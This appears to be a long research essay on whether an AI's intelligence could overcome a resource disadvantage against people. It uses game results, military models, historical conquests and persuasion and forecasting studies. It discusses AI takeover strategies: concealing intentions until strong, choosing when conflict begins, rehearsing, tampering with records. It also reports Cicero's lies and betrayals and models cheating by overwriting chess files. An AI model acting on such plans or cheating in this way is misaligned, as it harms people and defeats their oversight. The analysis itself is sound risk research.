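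None of these matches started the stronger side with fewer workers, soldiers or resources. Ordinary players often face a similar disadvantage, because the hardest opponents built into StarCraft II see the whole map and get extra income. One of titotal's readers wrote that built-in opponents in strategy games generally get such advantages and that humans reliably beat them anyway. The reader gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because the built-in programs play badly. A version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate people, and ranked above about 84% of them, won 96% of its games against the built-in elite opponent. Only the levels above elite get extra help, however, so this result does not show how far skill can make up for a smaller income. Testing that would require a match in which AlphaStar started with, say, half as many workers as a professional opponent.

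### Diplomacy

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe before the First World War. In each round, the seven players talk in private, write down their orders in secret, and reveal them all at once. Every unit is equally strong, so an attack on a defended territory succeeds only if other units support it. Another player can provide this support, but no rule forces players to keep their promises. With a loyal neighbour's support, a player with three units can defeat a player with four.

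Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero combined a planning system, which predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, with a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues reported in 2022 that it had played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8% of the points per game, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

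*AI Deception* (2023) found many cases in which Cicero misled people or broke its agreements. Playing as France in one game, it agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised to protect England. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany. It finished that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, Cicero's system went down for ten minutes, and it later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

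*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which studied about two dozen games between Cicero and people, concluded instead that Cicero won mainly through strategy. Cicero usually outplayed the humans but was not very good at persuading or deceiving them. The study translated the messages into a formal notation to compare what players proposed or promised with the orders they then gave.

The two findings are compatible, because a few successful lies do not make a player persuasive in general. Other evidence also favours strategy as the main explanation. Bakhtin and colleagues ran a separate tournament of 200 games without messages, and two programs related to Cicero had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games. Good tactics can evidently beat most people without conversation. But in ordinary Diplomacy, the others would probably ally against a player who said nothing,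 so Cicero's messages may have mattered even if they rarely changed anyone's mind. Having Cicero play the same people with and without messages would give a clearer answer.

General-purpose language models can now play the full game too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a system that lets any of them negotiate and give orders without special training. Larger models did better, and some made long-term plans and timed their betrayals of allies. In tests of how easily one model could manipulate another, attempts to override a model's instructions worked 31% of the time and lies worked 11%. The main opponents were two small models, Mistral-Small and Devstral-Small, so the results are weak evidence of how a strong model would do against experienced people. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones are far more capable.

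All of Cicero's league games began from the standard position, in which each player has three or four of the 22 units. In one sense every player starts at a huge disadvantage, with about a seventh of the forces on the board. Cicero's results show that a skilled player can do well despite this, as long as the other six do not unite. They do not show whether Cicero could recover from a worse start than its rivals by finding allies. Testing that would require a handicap experiment.

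### Whom secrecy helps

titotal conceded that secret information, a wider choice of strategies and the possibility of betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. These games support that in part.

Secrecy can help either side, depending on who has the secrets. Suppose an attacker with 6 units can strike either of two towns, and a defender with 10 units must hold both. The larger force wins at each town, and a tie goes to the defender.

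| Who can see the other side's forces first | Attacker's chance of taking a town |
|---|---|
| Only the defender | 0% |
| Neither side | 50% |
| Only the attacker | 100% |

If the defender can see the attack coming, 10 units are enough. If neither side can see the other, the defender needs 12 to be safe, and with 10 it can only guess which town to protect. Hiding its forces therefore helps the smaller side even when both sides are equally skilled. Skill helps further, because an attacker who can predict the defender's choice 70% of the time will win 70% of the time. Hiding forces also helps the larger side, because an attacker who could see where the defenders were would win every time.

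In games that start level, hidden information seems to protect the weaker player somewhat. Sokota and colleagues say that competent Stratego players beat top players more often than in games like chess, because everyone has to take risks and play partly at random. Ataraxos lost or drew a quarter of its games against Niemeijer, while the best chess engines almost never lose to a human in games without a handicap. This unpredictability may also help a clever side that starts with less, by making a comeback possible. DeepNash, for example, won a game after losing two of its best pieces, but one game is not enough to tell how often such comebacks succeed.

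A wider choice of strategies helps a player who has learned which ones work, and that may not be the more intelligent player. In the AlphaStar experiments, a version trained without human games was rated 149, below the "very easy" built-in opponent at 418. Versions that learned from people were rated as high as 1540 after the same amount of training. There were too many possible strategies for the program to find the good ones by trial and error. Ataraxos learned without human games, but it practised in 160 million games of its own. These results support titotal's point only for a side that can practise a great deal or learn from others' experience.

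Betrayal has the weakest support of the three. Cicero sometimes gained from breaking its word, but most of its success seems to have come from other things, and betrayal can turn the remaining players against whoever is winning. After Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with a human playing Russia, that player told it, "I think now you're just obviously a threat to everyone". A weak player can use the same fear to recruit allies against a strong player, even a clever one.

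## How a real conflict differs from a board game

A Diplomacy player who falls behind can look for allies, while a chess player has only the pieces on the board. People who argue about AI disagree on how much such differences matter, and some draw opposite conclusions from chess.

### What different people take from chess

titotal's main claim was that for any task there is some shortage of resources that no amount of intelligence can make good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chess much as Robert Miles did. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that predicting Stockfish's moves would take at least as much skill as Stockfish has, but that predicting its win would be easy. They expect the same of AIs that act in the real world. The smarter the AI, the harder it is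 to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

The prediction about Stockfish is safe because the two sides start with equal forces, but it would have failed in titotal's games at queen odds. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they mean an AI that is better than people at steering the world, as Stockfish is at steering a chess game. Such an AI would tend to get its way. But the ability to steer the world depends on resources as well as intelligence, so the disagreement with titotal is about how much intelligence alone would contribute.

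Several commenters on titotal's post thought that chess could not help settle how people would fare against an AGI. One wrote that we learn basically nothing about the advantage people would need from the handicap at which an amateur beats Stockfish. Another compared people in the real world to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting the rules. On this view, the world offers so many possible actions that a better player could improve on human play enormously. Someone else answered that the world is also very uncertain, so superior intelligence might help only on average over a long time and might not decide a single conflict. A defender of the experiment pointed out that Stockfish might have kept winning with hardly any pieces, which would have been a reason to worry more.

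Two other pairs of writers doubt that superhuman play in games has much to do with power. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that future AIs may process information far better than people do, but argue that this skill is worth less as plans get longer, because the world becomes too unpredictable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They think machines beat people at chess mainly because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters in few real tasks. But their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it covers only part of what a conflict might involve.

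### No rehearsals

The Leela odds bots became strong through repeated play, first against programs that imitated people and then in about a million games on Lichess. Losing a game did them no harm, and the next game started from the same position.

An AI that wanted to take power could not practise like this. Barak and Edelman point out that a program learning a game can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which is impossible in the real world. They also explain why it is hard to learn a long plan only from whether it succeeds. If each step had a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a program would complete a 400-step plan in only about one attempt in 800 million, and it would learn nothing useful from the failed attempts. In a game, developers can get round this by starting some practice games near the end.

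An AI could still rehearse parts of a takeover. It might practise breaking into computers on copies of real systems and learn to win people's trust through ordinary conversations. It might also train against simulated people, as the odds bots did. But Maia learned to imitate chess players from a huge record of their games, and no similar record exists of governments responding to a hostile AI.

General-purpose models can already organise some practice for themselves. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, an older version of the game AlphaStar learned. The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it ran against the seven strongest programs available. This does not prove that practice raised the scores, since better models may also run more practice games. Programs by the top model,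 GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written programs, partly because of the one-hour limit.

The lack of rehearsals probably favours people, because the engines' success in odds games depended heavily on practice. A failed takeover attempt would also warn people, whereas most of the bots' opponents learned little from a single win. But people could not rehearse much either, and they would be facing a kind of opponent nobody has fought before.

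### Acting outside the rules

Stockfish can only choose moves, but a general AI system with access to a computer can also interfere with the program that runs the game. In a study reported by Fortune (2025), Palisade Research told several language models to win a chess game against Stockfish. Many of them cheated, either by using Stockfish to find their own moves or by overwriting the game's files.

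Players who can edit the position do not need to overcome a material handicap, because they can add a queen as easily as move one. The researchers had given the models the access needed to edit the position, so the study did not test whether the models could have obtained that access themselves. It did show that a general system told to win a game will not necessarily keep to legal moves.

Something similar could happen outside chess wherever a computer keeps the record of who owns what. An AI that could alter bank records, for example, might gain a lot of money without earning it or fighting for it. It could not create a power station this way, though it might be able to take over the controls of an existing one.

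People can change the rules too. One commenter on titotal's post argued that human institutions would be easy to bring down, citing Nazi Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes. Another replied that Britain could have issued more secure notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth to its level a few years earlier. This works only if the attacker has not altered the records too. The freedom to break rules therefore favours the AI if everything important is on computers it can reach, and helps people more if they keep separate copies and can disconnect the machines.

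### Forces that change sides

A captured chess piece leaves the board, but in a real conflict a side can use the money and machines it captures, and people can switch sides. This makes it easier for the smaller side to catch up. Suppose one side has 10 units and the other has 30. If captured units disappear, the smaller side must take 20 without losing any to draw level. If they join the captor, as they do in the Japanese game shogi, it needs to take only 10.

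An AI might also build up its forces without capturing anything. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs would be dangerous even if they were no more capable than people, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. If they then coordinated against humanity, they might win. An odds game would be a poor model of this because it handicaps the AI, while in Karnofsky's scenario people would have the material disadvantage. One of titotal's readers added that an AI which had absorbed nearly all the world's information would already have a huge resource.

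Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives several reasons why an AI's intelligence might not quickly bring it power. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the American's power comes from other people's knowledge and from living in a society where people can easily work together. An AI slightly cleverer than any human would therefore still be far less capable than a whole society. Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant scientist.

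She adds that AIs may not be allowed to own property, hold office or keep what they earn. If an AI's wages go to its owner, its work makes the owner richer but does little for the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the system itself.

Grace also argues that intelligence does not overwhelm other advantages among people. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. To the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much about a superintelligence, she replies that the range of human ability is often large. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while estimates of the gap between an amateur and someone moving at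 random run from 400 to 2,800. But the earnings figures come from people who live under much the same laws and can each do only one person's work, whereas developers can run many copies of an AI. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI labour matters, and thinks that AIs as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over.

The possibility of changing sides seems to favour people early on, because they own the computers an AI runs on and can switch off the electricity. In chess terms, the AI would be playing with pieces its opponent could take back. That advantage would shrink if people came to depend on AIs to run the power stations, or if some people protected an AI because it was making them rich.

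### Choosing when the contest begins

Both chess players can see all the pieces and know that the game has started. An AI that planned to act against people could keep its plans secret until it was strong enough. In a post, titotal imagined a rogue AI that people caught early, while the world's armed forces could still destroy it. A reader objected that "a malevolent AGI isn't going to politely announce itself at its weakest position".

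In an odds match the organiser sets the handicap, but in a real conflict a side that can hide its intentions can choose its own handicap by choosing when the open conflict begins. This difference considerably weakens the comparison with odds games. If an AI could judge its chances accurately and wait as long as it liked, it would attack only when its remaining disadvantage was small enough to overcome. People could start with far more resources than they needed to win and never get to use them.

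But hiding takes skill, and an AI would need that skill while it was still weak. It might also have to hide for a long time. If its preparations had a 1% chance of exposure each week, they would stay secret for a year about 59% of the time, and for five years only about 7%. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might have to act before it was ready. It could also misjudge its position, as KataGo did when it was about to lose a ring of stones. And if many AIs had similar aims, people would probably catch some of the careless ones first and then look for the rest.

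Detection helps only if people act on it. They might disagree about what the evidence means, or decide the AI is too useful to switch off. Overall, the ability to hide favours the AI. Early discovery is possible, but titotal's example assumes it, and the chess results don't show how likely it is.

### Many opponents, with AIs of their own

A large team helps little in chess because it still gets only one move at a time. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day against AlphaZero. Its author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one. In a real conflict, a thousand people can do a thousand different things at once, and a defence that fails in one place may hold in another.

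A side with many people also gives its opponent more targets to deceive, bribe or frighten. One commenter on titotal's post objected to treating humanity as a single player, since an AI could exploit people separately. Another doubted that large numbers of people would ever coordinate against an AI. In the Diplomacy games, Cicero did well against six opponents who together had far more units, because they rarely acted as one side.

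Some of those people would have capable AIs of their own, which Barak and Edelman think changes the whole comparison. They are concerned about an AI with long-term goals, meaning one that plans over years. It would face people assisted by AIs that do shorter tasks, such as writing software or designing a bridge, whose results people can check. titotal had suggested a similar alliance.

Barak and Edelman illustrate their argument by comparing two companies. In the first, a human chief executive uses AI engineers and advisers. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the executive could understand and compare with the results. In the second, the chief executive is an AI. Its strategy might resemble a queen sacrifice that makes sense only to someone who has worked through a huge number of variations, so the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak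 and Edelman doubt that the second company would do much better, because such elaborate strategies break down in an unpredictable world.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, cites the history of "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. According to the reply, Garry Kasparov promoted centaur chess and argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the best computers, although the human had become useless around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human partner can now do little better than defer to the engine, but they attribute this to speed.

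The reply gives two strong counterexamples to the idea that human limits rarely matter outside chess, and speed was not the main problem in either. Human methods for predicting protein structure had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had spent years on. These examples do not show that a human partner is useless in politics or war, where there may be no quick way to check an answer.

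How much a human slows down a human-AI team depends on the task. Grace compares people who are good at mental arithmetic with people who need a calculator. The first group may find it easier to choose cheap groceries, but having to fetch a calculator hardly matters for a large financial decision. By the same reasoning, an AI acting alone would have its greatest advantage over such a team in a fast-moving fight, and a much smaller one in a slow project such as designing a new defence.

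All of this assumes people can trust their AIs. An assistant that secretly worked for the other side would be worse than none, and AIs built in similar ways might share the same faults. Grace thinks distrust will also make people less willing to give AIs important jobs, which would limit an AI's opportunities but also deprive people of some of its help. Whether the number of players favours people therefore depends on how well they cooperate and which side their AIs are on.

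### Facts that thought cannot supply

Everything a chess player needs to find the best move is on the board and in the rules, so more thinking can always help until the position is solved. In a real conflict, some necessary facts are missing. One commenter on titotal's post gave the locations of military bunkers and nuclear submarines as examples. An AI could not deduce these locations by thinking harder if the information it had contained no trace of them.

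In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limits on human ability. People are bad at chess because they cannot calculate enough. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task, and in medical research the main limit is a lack of knowledge. "Most tasks aren't like chess", he concludes. Even a brilliant researcher has to test a new drug on patients and wait for the results to find out whether it works. An AI can learn more by spying, buying information or running experiments, but each takes time and may expose the AI.

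Other facts do not exist yet. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a superintelligence with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead, because tiny errors in its measurements would grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, the forecast stays useful for

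T = d × log2(A / e)

days, where e is the error at the start and A is the largest error that anyone can tolerate. Suppose the error doubles every two days and starts at 1/32 of the tolerable size. The forecast is then useful for ten days, about as long as today's weather forecasts. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would add only 20 days, and measuring a million times more accurately would add 40.

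Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, an AI would find it harder to control a particular person precisely for a long time. But a manipulator may not need that much precision, and can adjust its approach after each response. One of titotal's commenters noted that controlling the planet's weather might even take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead.

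Barak and Edelman look for evidence of diminishing returns to intelligence in the test scores of Swedish army recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 6.7 on average, compared with 7.4 for future doctors and 6.2 for future mayors. They infer that leading an organisation over many years depends less on raw cognitive ability than medicine does. The evidence is weak, because companies and voters may not choose the people who would do the job best. Even if they did, a comparison within the human range could easily fail to show what far greater ability would add.

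A reader of their essay raised a more basic objection: an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that works, so showing that most such plans fail is not enough. The plan might also be simple, with room to adjust when something goes wrong. Grace makes a related point about headroom, her term for how far anyone could improve on human performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, since a careful person can always draw. But in a contest between two sides, even a small improvement can be valuable, because a player only has to be better than the opponent.

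Missing information and unpredictable events mostly favour the side with more resources, because it can keep reserves for whatever it failed to foresee, while the weaker side has to win by outthinking its opponent. Bad luck can still hurt the stronger side, as it does in backgammon, so uncertainty also gives the weaker side some chances it would never get in chess.

### Narrow programs and general models

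Most of the strongest game programs do only one thing. Stockfish cannot negotiate or write software, and a language model that can do both may play chess badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested some of the best reasoning models of the time against an engine on its weakest settings, mostly rated between 250 and 750. *Game Arena* (2026) compared ten models available in February 2026. The weaker models made more illegal moves as the game went on, and most of the serious errors came late. One likely reason is that opening moves appear very often in the text models learn from, while most later positions are new.

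In April, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported higher ratings from a different leaderboard. In October, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) described Queen, a language model that contains a network taken from Leela. The network evaluates the position, and the language model turns its output into a move and an explanation.

| Model | Chess rating | Source |
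|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 773 | *Game Arena* |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | *Game Arena* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1869 | Doroshenko |
| Queen without Leela's network | 514 | Novaknown |
| Queen | 2697 | Novaknown |
| Leela's network alone | 2987 | Novaknown |

The ratings come from different pools of players, so they are not directly comparable, and newer models may be considerably stronger. Still, the general models in the table are far below Stockfish's rating of 3549. Queen plays like a grandmaster only because of the network inside it, and it lost all 32 games it played without that network.

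In practice, a general model's own chess ability may hardly matter, because it can run an engine, as some of the models in the Palisade study did. But a person can download the same engine, and if both sides used it, the game would be about even. The AI's breadth would help it more in tasks where no good tool exists, or where it has to combine many skills faster than a person could switch between programs.

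An AI with broad abilities could also still be worse than people at some things. Stockfish has weaknesses besides fortresses. A commenter on *Generalisation isn't actually that important* mentions composed chess problems that are hundreds of moves deep. People can solve some of them by seeing that every move is forced, while an engine searches the alternatives without finding the solution. Such weaknesses rarely matter in an ordinary game of chess. They could matter more in a real conflict, because people would have many more ways to steer the contest towards them. But a general AI might also notice a weakness and find a way around it.

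Results from narrow programs could therefore overstate or understate how well a general AI would overcome a material disadvantage. An engine's lead over people at chess may be much larger than a general AI's lead at diplomacy or manufacturing. But a losing engine cannot persuade its opponent, earn money or switch to a different game, as a general AI might.

### A fairer experiment

Commenters on titotal's post suggested training an engine to play with the handicap, which Leela's developers have since done. They also suggested trying games closer to real life, such as StarCraft. Barak and Edelman would like to see how noise and unpredictability affect AI systems of different sizes. Researchers could add random events to a game and measure how quickly the larger system loses its lead.

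A more demanding experiment would use a new strategy game, so that neither side could have practised it or read about it. A general AI might start with a tenth of the money and units, while several people shared the rest. Everyone could trade, negotiate and hide their forces, and captured units would change sides. By repeating the experiment with different starting shares, researchers could find the share at which the AI won half the time. They could then vary the conditions one at a time:

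| Change to the game | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The AI plays 100 practice games first | The value of rehearsal |
| Nobody tells the people that one player is a hostile AI | The value of concealment |
| The AI decides when open fighting can begin | The value of choosing the moment |
| The people get a weaker AI as an assistant | How far tools close the gap |
| The people cannot talk to one another | The cost of poor coordination |
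| Random events happen more often | The value of prediction |

A hundred games under one set of conditions would measure a win rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. The original game and the six variations would therefore need 700 games at a single starting share, and several times as many to find the break-even share for each. The people would also learn from every game, so to keep it unfamiliar, the researchers would need either new players each time or a way to generate many games with different rules. They could reduce the number of games people have to play by running early trials with weaker AIs in their place, though those AIs might cooperate much better or worse than people do.

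The researchers would also have to decide what counts as cheating. Keeping the game's files out of the AI's reach would make the results easier to interpret, but would remove one of the main ways a general AI differs from a chess engine. One solution would be to put simulated banks and computer networks inside the game and let every player attack them. Money prizes would motivate people to try hard, but no prize could make them behave as they would if their lives depended on the result.

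## Evidence from war, persuasion and forecasting

Until someone runs such an experiment, the nearest evidence comes from outside games. Military theorists have long tried to work out how much better a small army has to be to beat a large one. In 2026, researchers compared AI directly with expert humans at persuasion and forecasting, two skills that an AI with few resources of its own would probably need.

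### How much better a smaller army has to be

During the First World War, the Russian officer Mikhail Osipov and the British engineer Frederick Lanchester independently wrote equations for how two armies wear each other down. Let A and B be the number of units on each side. Each unit of A destroys enemy units at a rate α, and each unit of B does so at a rate β. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

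dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. The two sides are evenly matched when αA² = βB², which is Lanchester's square law. A force of 10 has to be nine times as effective per unit to match a force of 30. If the units are equally effective, the 30 destroy the 10 and have about 28 left.

Numbers matter less in hand-to-hand fighting, where soldiers fight one on one and the extra ones wait their turn, and when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more to hit. In both cases αA − βB stays constant instead. Under this linear law, the force of 10 needs to be only three times as effective, unit for unit, to match the 30. If the units were equally effective, the 30 would have 20 left.

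The square law also shows how a small force can reduce its disadvantage. If the 10 can fight the 30 as three separate groups of 10, one after another, the break-even condition becomes α × 10² = β × (10² + 10² + 10²), and the 10 need to be only three times as effective, not nine. Dividing the enemy this way takes skill, and in this example it helps as much as tripling the effectiveness of every unit in the smaller force.

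Real battles fit these laws only loosely. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law to the battle of Iwo Jima and closely reproduced the daily record of American losses. The fit implied that each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as an American attacker, presumably because the defenders had bunkers and tunnels. The defenders still lost. The Americans outnumbered them by about 3.4 to one, so if all the Americans had landed at once, the defenders would have needed to be more than eleven times as effective to win.

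Engel chose the two rates to match the battle, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes examined daily data from two larger battles, Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic laws fitted the data particularly well, and none fitted consistently better than the others. The US Army still uses modified versions in many simulations, but the laws are more useful for showing why numbers matter than for predicting who will win.

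The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz concluded from earlier European battles that even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an enemy with twice the strength. Those armies had similar weapons and training, so this is a judgement about generalship alone. If the square law held, his conclusion would mean that a great general could rarely make an army four times as effective. A much more intelligent general might do better, but there are no historical examples to check this against.

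### Small forces that took over large societies

Clausewitz's limit did not seem to apply to the Spanish and Portuguese in the early 16th century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important trading ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that an AI might take over in a similar way. He was replying to the view that taking over the world first requires having more power than everyone else combined, or growing much faster for a while. He thought the invaders had won mainly through better technology and strategy, but warned that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI.

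The usual reply is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, killed the emperor and wrecked the army's chain of command. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor too, a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had then fought a civil war over the succession. When readers raised this point, Kokotajlo added the condition that the target society must be in some disarray. He did not think this weakened his argument much, because such disarray is fairly common. He thought the important factor was that the invaders could find local factions willing to help them overthrow the main power.

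Cortés relied heavily on such factions. According to Kokotajlo's post, by the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 Native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards made up roughly 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been about the same size, so in Lanchester's terms this was not a small force beating a large one. Cortés's achievement was to end up in charge of the alliance, which he then betrayed.

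Pizarro's case is more extreme, since he entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor Atahualpa in a surprise attack at a meeting where most of Atahualpa's attendants were unarmed. Historians also stress weapons. Matthew Restall, for example, counts steel swords among the main Spanish advantages, along with disease and divisions among the Native peoples, and gives less credit to guns and horses.

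Disease cannot explain Afonso's victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. The Portuguese also had a smaller technological lead there, though their ships carried powerful guns. But Afonso took ports and sea routes, not whole societies, and he lost Goa within months of first capturing it.

None of this is direct evidence about intelligence, since there is no reason to think the invaders were cleverer than the people they attacked. But they did have some useful knowledge their opponents lacked. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's capture of the Aztec emperor, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of it. An AI might have a similar advantage if it had read about every coup in history, although its opponents could read about them too.

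Kokotajlo also picked three successes, and a similar expedition failed. In 1528 the conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of those who went inland are known to have survived. The three successes show that a small group can sometimes take control of a much larger society by joining its existing conflicts. They do not show how often this works, or how much of it an AI could achieve by intelligence without new weapons or an epidemic.

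### Persuasion in open conversations

Cortés needed allies more than soldiers, and an AI without an army would also have to get people to help it. Meta's program Cicero seems to have won at Diplomacy mostly through strategy rather than persuasion, but newer models are good at changing people's minds.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

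The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some prepared extensively. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
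|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

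The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and it mattered little whether the claims were true.

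The AI's individual messages seem to have been about as persuasive as an expert's, but it could fit much more into each one. A chess engine, by contrast, gets one move per turn like its opponent and wins because its moves are better.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

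The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Persuasion in secret

People in those experiments were being paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then divided them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

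- One group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Velez and colleagues measured opinion on a scale built from three survey questions. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

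The secret chatbot often had no opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had had a conversation that mentioned it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the service for all three groups, but 40% of the secret chatbot's users still never encountered the subject. Lack of opportunity does not explain the whole difference between the secret chatbot and the open conversation. If all of the secret chatbot's effect came from the other 60%, it would average 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The secret chatbot was also instructed to mention basic income only in passing, and at most once in a relevant session, so it could not use most of what made the AI persuasive in the other study.

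The comparison also favours the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it would shrink from 21 points to about 3 within a year.

These results are reassuring about the risk of a chatbot quietly changing the opinions of millions of people. They are less reassuring about an AI that needs help from a few people and can talk to them openly, for example by offering to make them rich. Neither study tested anything like persuading an engineer to break a security rule, where the stakes are much higher and the engineer has good reason to be suspicious.

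### Forecasting against the best humans

An AI planning against people would also need to predict their reactions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that human limits matter little in most real tasks, chose forecasting and persuasion as tests of their view. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they write that both have a high "irreducible error" and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

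The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Researchers often compare forecasts by their Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' score 0.017 better than that of the best language models, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the time.

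By July 2026 that lead had probably disappeared. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. A system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute was comparing new AI systems with an old human result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But the objection is fair, and the institute listed the same problem as a caveat.

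The forecasting site Metaculus avoids it by giving both sides the same new questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions in early 2026, without the bots seeing the professionals' answers. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

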